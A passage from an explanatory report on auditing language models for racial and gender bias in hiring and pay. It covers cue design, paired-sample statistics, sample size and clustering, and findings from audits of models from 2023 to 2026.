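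Such checks have given very different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) asked models to guess the race of users seeking medical, legal or salary advice. When a note gave a typically Black first name, GPT-5.2 guessed Black in 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the list the name came from. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did so in 4.7% to 11.2%. Both were right more than 99% of the time when the note stated the user's race. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its check recovered the intended race almost perfectly, and that guesses about socioeconomic status tracked race. One likely reason for the difference is that Morla and colleagues used surnames as well as first names. Another may be that Tonneau and colleagues let the models answer "Unknown".

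A model that answers "Unknown" when asked to guess a person's race may still be reacting to the cue. OLMo2-7B never guessed that a user was Black from a request in African American English, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice. Training may also teach a model to avoid guessing people's race, which would lower its score on this check without making it treat them alike.

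When Tonneau and colleagues analysed the advice, the race a model guessed usually predicted its answers better than the race they had tried to signal. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the guessed race was associated with a difference of about $1,240, and the intended race with one of $238, which could be due to chance. This suggests that names whose intended race the model doesn't recognise shrink the measured difference. But the researchers didn't assign the guesses at random, so the names a model recognises as Black may also be the ones it associates most strongly with class.

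They also compared three lists of names, including Elder and Hayes's, using the 50 most distinctive names for each combination of race and gender. Few names appeared on more than one list, but the lists changed the models' answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. This agreement may not show that the choice of list hardly matters. The answers for Black and White names also correlated at about 0.99, so much of the agreement between lists may come from giving the model any name at all.

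### Changing several cues at once

Real résumés often reveal identity through more than a name. In their November 2026 study, Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public dataset and made twelve versions of each, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. They changed four kinds of cue:

- the name and its title, such as Mr. or Ms.
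- the pronouns
- a passage about memberships and, for some groups, languages
- descriptions of the applicant, with words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women

They gave these to five models released before 2025: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter, who often relied on intuition and had no training in avoiding bias, and a senior expert with fairness training. In each role, the model estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

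When told to use the entire profile, every model in both roles gave the male versions higher average salaries. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715, or 1.0% to 2.8% of the average for the female versions. The senior role reduced the gap significantly only for GPT-3.5. Telling the models to judge by the name alone, while showing them the whole résumé, increased the gap in eight of the ten cases. That instruction may have caused the models to use the name, so the result is a poor guide to normal use.

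These gaps don't show how much the name mattered, because the male and female versions also described the applicants differently. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 300 of the résumés, using only the Black and White versions and leaving out GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had retired. They paired the male and female identity headers (name, title and pronouns) with the male and female descriptions in all four combinations.

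The header effect is the average change in salary from switching the header while the description stays the same. The description effect is the reverse. Together they add up exactly to the difference between the original male and female versions. The table gives them as percentages of the average female salary:

| Model | Role | Header | Descriptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
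| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19* | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | +0.45* | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama | Recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Llama | Senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | Senior expert | +0.47* | +2.85 | +3.32 |

*Not statistically significant. Totals can differ slightly because of rounding.*

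The male header significantly raised the salary in four of the eight cases, where it accounted for between 32% and 59% of the total. The male descriptions raised it in all eight, but some of them sound like qualifications. A "board committee chair" might reasonably earn more than a "people manager", whatever their gender. The header effect is therefore closer to what a correspondence audit is meant to measure. GPT-4o-mini showed no sign of a header effect favouring men.

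The written recommendations show even more clearly how a rich cue can mislead. The models used warmer adjectives for women, largely because they repeated the adjectives that the researchers had put in the résumés. With the descriptions held fixed, the header had almost no detectable effect on how warm or assertive the language was.

The racial comparisons had a different problem. Keita and colleagues asked four of the models to identify the group in 504 of the versions, and counted "cannot tell" as a failure:

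| Intended group | Identified from full profile | Identified from title and name |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Asian | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| Black | 98.5% | 45.8% |
| Hispanic | 99.7% | 83.9% |
| Native American | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| White | 7.7% | 30.4% |

The membership passages made Black applicants much easier to recognise and White applicants harder to recognise, perhaps because an alumni network and local volunteering don't suggest a particular race. The models were therefore comparing applicants whose race was obvious with White applicants whose race they mostly wouldn't identify. White and Native American versions also received the lowest salaries on average, although the order varied between models. That could reflect race, the clarity of the cue or the content of the passages. For example, the Black version mentioned a society of engineers and volunteering in science education,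 which a recruiter might value regardless of the applicant's race.

### Thin cues and rich ones

Stating race or gender outright gives the evaluator the least additional information. It avoids surnames, differences in token count and most hints about class, but it is unlike most real applications. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, suggest that it may also trigger a guarded answer, because developers train models to be careful about protected characteristics. They tested this by giving four open models six medical cases with the patient's identity either stated or suggested only by a name. Neither version produced a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions to prescribe opioids.

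The results of Tonneau and colleagues also give little support to the idea that names reveal bias that labels hide. Names produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, while explicit labels separated the two groups more. The choice of cue mattered a great deal, since in eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues for race gave clear differences in opposite directions. The cues included dialect and earlier conversations, which change much more of the text than a name does.

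An auditor who wants to know whether a model reacts to perceived race or gender should start with a cue that conveys little else, because a richer cue leaves too many other explanations for the result. To learn how its own applicants will fare, a company needs the richer cues that appear in their résumés, and those cues have to match how people present themselves. A language model generated Keita and colleagues' descriptions, and no human raters checked them.

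Their second experiment shows how to get some of the benefits of both: build a realistic bundle of cues, then switch its parts separately. Switching all four cue types independently between two groups would take sixteen versions of each résumé, which is practical when a model is evaluating them.

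## How many pairs, names and documents does an audit need?

An auditor can send a model as many pairs as the budget allows, so audits of models often report very large samples. But the number of pairs can mislead, because a thousand pairs made from ten résumés hold much less information than the same number made from a thousand résumés. Similarly, ten thousand comparisons of Emily with Lakisha include only two names.

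### An audit of 1,000 pairs

Suppose an auditor shows a judge 1,000 matched pairs of documents and asks for a yes or no on each document. The judge gives both documents the same verdict in 900 pairs. It accepts only the group A version in 60 pairs and only the group B version in 40. The gap in acceptance rates is (60 − 40) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points.

The 900 pairs with matching verdicts add nothing to the gap, so the question is whether luck could produce a split of 60 to 40. If the cue made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, compares the two counts, b and c:

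χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (20 − 1)² / 100 = 3.61

The p-value is about 0.06, meaning that if the cue didn't matter, a split at least this uneven would turn up about 6% of the time. The result just misses significance at the usual 5% level.

The "− 1" in the formula adjusts for counts being whole numbers. *power pairedproportions*, an entry in the manual for the statistics program Stata, omits it, which gives a statistic of 4.00 and a p-value of 0.046, just reaching significance. An exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.057, so the corrected formula is the better approximation here. Still, a result that depends on this choice does not support a firm conclusion.

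Ignoring the pairing makes the test much less sensitive. If the judge accepts about half of all documents, the two acceptance rates are 51% and 49%. An unpaired test treats them as coming from two separate samples of 1,000, which raises the standard error of the gap from 1.0 to 2.2 points and gives a p-value of 0.37. The unpaired test would need about five times as many documents to match the paired one, because differences in résumé quality add noise to it but cancel out within matched pairs.

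### Two formulas for the sample size

The number of pairs needed for a yes-or-no audit depends on the gap that the auditor wants to detect, g, and the share of pairs that will be discordant, d:

n = [1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − g²)]² / g²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the audit will detect a real gap of size g four times out of five. Since g² is usually tiny compared with d, the formula is close to n = 7.85 d / g². Detecting a 2-point gap with 10% of pairs discordant therefore takes about 1,960 pairs. The audit of 1,000 pairs had only about a 52% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed, so a 1-point gap would take nearly 8,000.

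For scores, the auditor needs the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, s:

n = 7.85 s² / g²

If the score difference between the two versions of a document has a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting an average difference of half a point takes 785 pairs. Without pairing, if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across documents, it would take about 6,280 documents in each group.

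The auditor has to guess d or s before the audit begins. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) point out in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* that this is difficult, and they later recommended a small pilot. A pilot is easy to run with a model, and it also lets the auditor plant a disparity of known size and check that the analysis finds it.

### Ten documents are not a thousand

Both formulas assume that the pairs are independent. Suppose the auditor made the 1,000 pairs from only ten base résumés, 100 from each, by varying the names and job postings. If the name matters more on one résumé, perhaps because a thin work history makes the judge's decision close, it will tend to matter more in all 100 pairs made from that résumé.

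The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. Give each pair a value of +1 if it favours group A, −1 if it favours group B and 0 if the verdicts match. Then ρ is the share of the variation in these values that lies between documents. If m is the number of pairs from each document, clustering inflates the variance of the gap by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

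Even if ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,000 pairs give about as much information as 168 independent pairs. The standard error rises from 1.0 to 2.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval around the 2-point gap runs from about −3 to +7.

| Base documents | Pairs from each | Total pairs | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.95 | 168 |
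| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.95 | 513 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50.95 | 196 |

As the last row shows, sending ten times as many pairs from the same ten documents barely helps, because the effective sample cannot exceed 200, the number of documents divided by ρ. To reach the 1,960 independent pairs that a 2-point gap requires, the auditor would need 284 documents with ten pairs each, or at least 98 documents with an unlimited number of pairs.

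Joanna Lahey and Ryan Beasley, in a chapter of *Audit Studies* (2018), edited by Gaddis, suggest assuming a correlation between 0.10 and 0.30 when there is no pilot to estimate it from. But that range describes how similarly one employer responds to several applicants. Pairing removes much of that similarity, so ρ for the differences within pairs may be lower, and an auditor should estimate it directly.

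Gao and colleagues handled clustering well in one respect. They made four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings and used a cluster bootstrap, in which they resampled the postings with replacement 2,000 times, keeping each posting's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap each time. This changed none of their main conclusions, which is unsurprising with so many postings and so few pairs from each.

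### Few names treated as many

The bootstrap resampled postings but not names, and names form clusters too. Bertrand and Mullainathan used nine first names for each combination of race and sex. Among the Black women's names, callback rates ranged from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony. Emily, one of the white women's names, had a rate of 7.9%. Each name went out on only about 200 résumés, so chance explains part of this spread. Still, a study using only Ebony and Emily would have found a gap favoring the Black name, the opposite of the overall result.

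Suppose a model's average scores for different names within one group have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the auditor picks k names for each group, the choice of names alone gives the gap between the groups' average scores a standard error of √(2/k) points. That is 0.71 points with four names per group, 0.32 with twenty and 0.20 with fifty. Testing the same names on more résumés would not reduce this error.

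With a model, the auditor can measure the effect of each name almost exactly, which makes it more tempting to generalize from a few names. But even exact results for Aisha and three other names don't establish how the model treats Black women's names in general. The auditor can address this by using many more names, which takes almost no extra effort with a model, and by resampling names as well as documents when calculating the uncertainty. An auditor can also leave out one name at a time and check whether the gap remains.

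### Template bias

Adding documents helps only if they differ in ways that could change the measured bias. Early correspondence audits often used a handful of résumé templates, perhaps as many as eight, and changed the names by hand. Lahey and Beasley call the resulting problem template bias. Suppose employers reject older applicants only when those applicants lack computer experience, and every template lists it. The audit would find no age discrimination, however many résumés the researchers sent.

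Templates also make characteristics vary together. If the "strong" résumé has both a better degree and a better job history, researchers can't tell which one employers responded to, or which one changed the effect of the cue. Lahey and Beasley wrote a free program, Resume Randomizer, that assembles each résumé from parts, each with its own probability of appearing. Researchers can then estimate each part's effect and its interaction with the cue.

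Language models can now write thousands of résumés in an afternoon, but using them may hide template bias rather than remove it. Résumés that one model writes from one prompt often share a structure, a tone and a typical career path, so a thousand of them could amount to only a few dozen independent documents. Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing each résumé's contents at random before the model writes it, or by using a sample of real documents.

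### Should the same evaluator see both versions?

Some field researchers send each employer one application instead of a pair to avoid making recruiters suspicious. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson show in their chapter of the Gaddis volume that the efficiency of pairing depends on how often employers treat both applicants alike, although textbooks often recommend pairing as more efficient. For a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, researchers need 603 pairs if employers give both applicants the same answer 85% of the time, 1,035 pairs if they do so 75% of the time, and 2,305 if 55%. For the same gap and power, an unpaired study never needs more than about 2,100 applications per group.

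Their rule of thumb is to pair when agreement exceeds 50%, but they note exceptions when callback rates are very high or very low, because chance alone then produces high agreement. If employers call 10% of each group and decide each case independently, the two decisions will agree in 82% of pairs, mostly because both applicants are rejected. Pairing reduces the number of observations needed only if agreement is higher than chance would produce. In the three researchers' own study of arrest records, which covered 300 employers, the two decisions agreed in 78% of pairs, compared with about 57% expected by chance, so pairing did reduce the number needed.

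A model usually gives both members of a pair the same verdict more often than an employer does. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, did so for 94% of the race pairs in the audit by Gao and colleagues, and the newer models ranged from 85% to 98%. Suspicion isn't a problem either, so there is rarely a reason not to use pairs, although the gain is small for a model that accepts or rejects nearly everyone.

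### When applicants affect each other

Sending several applications to the same employer causes another problem, because applicants with different names can face different competition. Suppose an employer receives two White-named and two Black-named applications. Each White-named applicant competes with one White-named and two Black-named applicants, while each Black-named applicant competes with two White-named and one Black-named applicant. If employers react to the competition, the callback gap combines that reaction with the effect of the name.

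In *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, Phillips (2019) found that applicants who happened to compete against stronger rivals got more callbacks, not fewer. One explanation is that employers judge the whole pool by the applications they see, and look elsewhere if it seems weak.

Phillips's 2017 draft describes how to detect this. Researchers usually fix the number of applicants from each race, but they often assign other traits independently, so some applicants face stronger competition by chance. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, doubling the neighbourhood income of all the other applicants raised their callback rate by 4.8 points and the remaining applicant's by 4.6 points. Across seven experiments, the spillover to other applicants averaged 31% of the benefit to the applicant whose résumé improved.

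If β is the direct effect of a Black-sounding name and δ is the strength of the spillover, an experiment with equal numbers of each race measures β(1 − δ). Positive spillovers therefore make discrimination look smaller than it is. In the published paper, Phillips estimated that correcting for them raises measured discrimination by 30% on average. Phillips assumed that race spills over in proportion to its direct effect, as other traits do, but this is hard to test with the existing data. Researchers can avoid the problem by sending one application per employer, or by choosing each applicant's race independently.

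The problem doesn't arise when a model reads one document per request, but it does when a judge compares two answers or ranks a list of candidates, because the prompt then includes the competitors. An auditor testing rankings should assign the cue to each candidate independently, so one list of ten might contain seven Black names and another only three.

### Repeated calls and temperature zero

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the word it rates most probable. Gao and colleagues used this setting and described the decisions as deterministic. They nearly are, but the same request can still get different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how the results are rounded.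 If "yes" and "no" are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can flip the verdict.

An auditor can measure how often verdicts change at random by sending the same document twice with the same name. If the two verdicts differ 3% of the time, changing the name would appear to change about 3% of verdicts even if the model were unaffected by names. Random flips go equally in both directions on average, so they don't create a gap between groups. But they would make up most of the changes behind a claim such as "the name changed 5% of decisions", which would therefore overstate the bias.

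Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FAIRPAIR*, built this comparison into their measure. They had six models continue sentences about John or Jane at work, sampling many continuations of each, and rewrote the John texts to be about Jane. They compared the difference between the two sets with the variation within each set. For every model except GPT-2, the difference was larger than random variation would explain. The most capable models, LLaMA-13B and InstructGPT, had smaller absolute differences than the others but larger ones relative to their random variation, because their output varied less. These models are outdated, but it is still true that a small bias can be easy to detect in a consistent model without being any more harmful.

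Repeating a request averages out the randomness, but it gives no information about new documents. Suppose that the effect of a name on the score has a standard deviation of 3 points across documents, and that repeated scores of the same document have one of 4 points. The table shows the standard error of the average gap:

| Documents | Calls per version | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
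| 50 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.49 |
| 50 | Unlimited | 0.42 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.29 |

The second and fourth rows use the same number of calls, but calls on new documents give a much more precise answer than repeated calls on the same documents.

### Multiple testing and trivial gaps

An auditor who tests fourteen unbiased models, each at the 5% level, has about a 51% chance of finding a "significant" gap in at least one. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so Gao and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0036 for each of their fourteen models. The racial gaps for Grok 4.1 Fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.041) are significant at the 5% level but fail this stricter test. The other significant gaps pass it.

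The problem grows quickly when tests are easy to run. Fourteen models, five cues and four prompts make 280 tests, of which about fourteen would be significant at the 5% level by chance. A Bonferroni correction may then be too strict to detect modest effects. The auditor can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. Neither method works if the auditor tries many prompts and reports only the interesting ones. Lahey and Beasley recommend registering the main hypotheses in advance, while leaving room for exploratory analysis that later studies can check.

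With very large samples, by contrast, almost any real difference is statistically significant. In a million independent pairs, 10% of them discordant, a gap of 0.07 percentage points, or seven decisions in 10,000, would be significant. Even 24,024 pairs can reliably detect a gap of about 0.4 points if 5.8% of them are discordant, as they were for GPT-3.5-turbo. A p-value doesn't show whether such a gap matters, which depends on how many people the system screens. Auditors should report the gap with its confidence interval. They should also decide beforehand the largest gap they would ignore, which makes an equivalence test possible.

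### What an average hides

A judge with a 2-point average gap might slightly favour group A on every document, or strongly favour it on a few. In the example with ten base documents, nine of them could have 40 discordant pairs in each direction, and the tenth could have 20 that favour group A and none that favour group B. The gap would then be 20 points on the tenth document and would average zero across the other nine.

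Kline, Rose and Walters could look for this kind of concentration among employers because their Fortune 500 experiment sent up to 1,000 applications to each firm. Firms' measured gaps would differ by chance even if all firms behaved identically, so they separated this sampling error from the real variation. The real racial gaps had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points between firms, almost as large as the average gap of 2.1 points. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. They identified 23 firms that discriminated against Black applicants, controlling the false discovery rate at 5%.

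The gender results show even more clearly why the average isn't enough. The average gap was close to zero, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms.

It is harder to detect discrimination in a single job opening, where researchers can send only a few applications. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, and in the published version, *Reasonable Doubt* (2021), found a way to do it by looking at combinations of callbacks. Let p_W and p_B be the probabilities that a particular employer calls a White-named and a Black-named applicant. With two applicants of each kind, the share of employers who call both White-named applicants estimates the average of p_W², and the other combinations work similarly. The researchers can then calculate how much the gap varies between jobs:

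average of (p_W − p_B)² = average of p_W² − 2 × average of p_W p_B + average of p_B²

Suppose that 6% of employers call both White-named applicants, 4% call both Black-named ones, and 4.5% call both members of a mixed pair. The mean squared gap in callback probability is then 0.06 − 2 × 0.045 + 0.04 = 0.01, so a typical gap is about 10 points in one direction or the other. If the average gap is only 2 points, most of the discrimination must come from a minority of jobs, or from jobs that favor different groups. Sending one application from each group would not be enough for this calculation, because researchers could not see whether the same employer would call two White-named applicants.

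In three sets of experimental data, Kline and Walters found that most jobs barely discriminated and a few discriminated heavily. They estimated that at least 13% of the jobs in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment discriminated against Black applicants. The same approach can assess a single employer who calls both White-named applicants and neither Black-named one. If a fair employer calls each applicant with probability p, the probability of this pattern is p²(1 − p)², which is at most one in sixteen and far lower for employers who rarely call anyone. For a more recent experiment, they estimated that at least 85% of the jobs with this pattern discriminated. They also calculated that sending ten applications to each job would identify 7% to 10% of the discriminating jobs and wrongly flag fewer than 0.2% of the others.

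Auditors of models don't need such indirect methods. They can show a judge the same document hundreds of times under different names, which no employer would tolerate, and estimate the gap for that document directly. They should then use new names to retest the documents with the largest gaps, because the most extreme of many estimates are usually due partly to chance.

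## What have résumé audits of language models found?

Early résumé audits of language models found biases in several directions. Some models favoured White applicants, as employers in the field experiments did, while others favoured women or gave Black men the lowest scores. In a 2026 test of fourteen models, the oldest preferred White and male names, and most of the newer ones leaned slightly the other way. Other recent work shows that an average bias near zero can hide gaps in particular occupations, and that some screening tools look fair because they barely assess qualifications.

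### Models from 2023 and 2024

In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), Haozhe An and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to write an email telling a named applicant the outcome of their job application. Overall, White men's names got the most acceptances and Hispanic men's names the fewest, but the order changed with the wording of the prompt.

*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B with 320 first names. The models tended to hire applicants with White women's names and recommended salaries that differed by up to 5% between equally qualified groups.

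The largest of the early studies, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues, 2025), had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' identities assigned at random. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men scored lower than other applicants. At a typical cutoff, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Comparing only Black with White applicants would have obscured this pattern, because the bonus for women partly offsets the penalty for Black men.

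Two more studies found that models favoured groups that employers have often treated worse. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on applications for teaching jobs and found that they slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. This criterion is loose because bias in any one of several industries is enough to meet it.

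Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found the opposite in a different kind of model, the embedding model. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A recruiter's search tool can rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description. Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models on more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models favored White-associated names in 85% of the tests and Black-associated names in fewer than 10%. They favored women's names in only 11%, and never favored Black men's names over White men's.

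These percentages are shares of statistical tests, each of which compares how often a model selected résumés from two groups. The 85% figure therefore doesn't mean that white names got 85% of the places, and some of the significant differences may be small. Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reported that the models preferred male-sounding names nearly 90% of the time. That figure seems to count every test that didn't favor women's names as favoring men's, including tests that found no significant difference.

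### A change of direction

These studies used different prompts, names and outcomes, so comparing them can't show whether newer models behave differently from older ones. Gao and colleagues gave fourteen models from different years the same task, which was to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to call back applicants for entry-level jobs. The postings came from the same mix of firms as in the Fortune 500 experiment. The racial comparison used 24,024 pairs per model, and the gender comparison used 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models.

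The table shows the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means that the model favoured White or male names.

| Model | Release | Callback rate | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
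| Llama 3.3 70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37* | −0.03* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40* | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
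| Gemma 4 31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

*\*Not significant after correction for testing many models. Callback rates are from the racial comparison. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.*

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names. It called back only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap of 2.12 points is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. Seven of the thirteen later models clearly favoured Black names. Nine of the twelve later models in the gender comparison clearly favoured women.

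The gaps in percentage points understate GPT-3.5-turbo's bias, because the model accepted 91% of applicants, which left little room for names to affect the result. Converted into standard deviations, assuming equal spread, its racial gap is about 0.13, between the 0.07 of the Fortune 500 experiment and the 0.22 of the Boston and Chicago one. Llama 3.1 8B's gap of 3.01 points is only about 0.08 standard deviations, in favour of Black names. The largest effect in the table is Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, at about 0.18.

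### How solid is the reversal?

Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal. Post-training is the stage at which developers take a model trained on large amounts of text and teach it to behave as a helpful assistant. In their view, early models reproduced the biases in their training text, later post-training overcorrected them, and more recent methods have moved models towards neutrality. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training. Neither team tested this explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after post-training.

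The last step of the account has the weakest support. OpenAI's models do go from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, and Qwen3.5's gap is larger than GPT-4o-mini's.

The first step depends on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, so anything peculiar to it could look like a feature of its generation. Other studies found that it favoured women. It was among the models that gave women higher scores in the study by Jiafu An and colleagues, and one of the two that preferred White women's names in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*. The evidence that older models favoured men therefore depends on how the researchers asked. The studies agree somewhat more on race, since Jiafu An and colleagues also found a penalty on Black men.

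The audit used one prompt, which allowed only a one-word answer. The researchers also switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, so its near-zero gaps may not hold when it reasons before answering. The postings contained only the firm, job title, location and date. The models had no requirements to compare the applicant against, so the task was quite unlike ordinary screening. Many of the models were small or inexpensive versions, and the results may not apply to their developers' strongest systems.

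The results for GPT-OSS-120B are also inconsistent. It called back 13% of applicants in the racial comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, although the profiles were built in the same way. The difference is unexplained and could be due to a fault in how the researchers collected or read the model's answers, so its row deserves less trust than the others.

Other evidence supports the finding that recent models tend to favour women in hiring decisions. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more suitable. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so neither name could benefit from having the better CV. All 22 models chose women more often.

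Pay recommendations can show the opposite bias from hiring decisions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay. Some models offered women about 89 cents for each dollar they offered men. Keita and colleagues also found higher salary estimates for men, though with much smaller gaps. An audit that measured only callbacks or only salaries would miss one of these opposing biases.

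One possible explanation is that the two questions draw on different things the models have learned. A salary estimate may reflect what women in the occupation earn, which is lower on average, while a hiring verdict looks more like a test of fairness. No one seems to have tested this directly.

### When opposite gaps cancel out

Among the Fortune 500 employers, some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so the average gender gap was close to zero. A model's gender gaps can cancel out across occupations in the same way.

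*Automating inequality?*, published in the journal PNAS in November 2026, examined gender bias in how language models write and score résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random in the prompt. Models then scored the résumés and suggested salaries. The average gender gap in scores was near zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones.

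In a comment for SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School reports a gap in scores of about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. He also reports that in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. The average gap in recommended pay was 1.6%, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The difference in scores is small, but it affects enough candidates near the cutoff to produce a screening gap larger than any racial gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

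Carrasco Farré argues that earlier studies contradicted each other because gaps cancel out across jobs. This probably explains some of the disagreement, since two audits with different mixes of jobs could easily report different averages. But it can't explain why all 22 models Rozado tested favoured women overall, or why models that favour women in hiring also recommend lower pay for them.

Earlier work also suggested that occupation matters. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, the published version of Rozado's paper, cites a 2024 audit of ChatGPT in which Louis Lippens found gender bias in jobs atypical for the applicant's gender. In *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) changed only the name and stated gender on synthetic Mexican CVs in six occupational categories, and found gaps that differed between occupations. Gao and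 colleagues don't break down their results by occupation, so the near-zero gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini could conceivably result from larger gaps in opposite directions that cancel out across occupations.

An auditor can guard against this by reporting the gap for each occupation, or by plotting it against the share of women in the occupation. With 98 occupations, some gaps will be large by chance, so a trend across all of them is better evidence than a few large gaps.

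### When the model writes the résumé

*Automating inequality?* also studied résumés written by language models, before any screening. The researchers removed direct references to gender, but a classifier could still identify the intended gender with 81% accuracy. The models had therefore written noticeably different résumés for men and women.

Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes a similar experiment, in which Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write almost 17,300 résumés per gender for 54 occupations. The women's résumés described younger and less experienced applicants. ChatGPT then gave these résumés lower scores.

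This bias would be hard to find with a name-swap audit of the screener. A résumé that shows less experience may deserve a lower score, so a screener that ignored names could still score the women's résumés lower. The discrimination would have happened earlier, when ChatGPT invented the experience. Giving the model a full work history leaves it less to invent, and Bot Mutiny reports that more specific details about education and experience reduced some of the differences.

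### Does a model prefer its own résumés?

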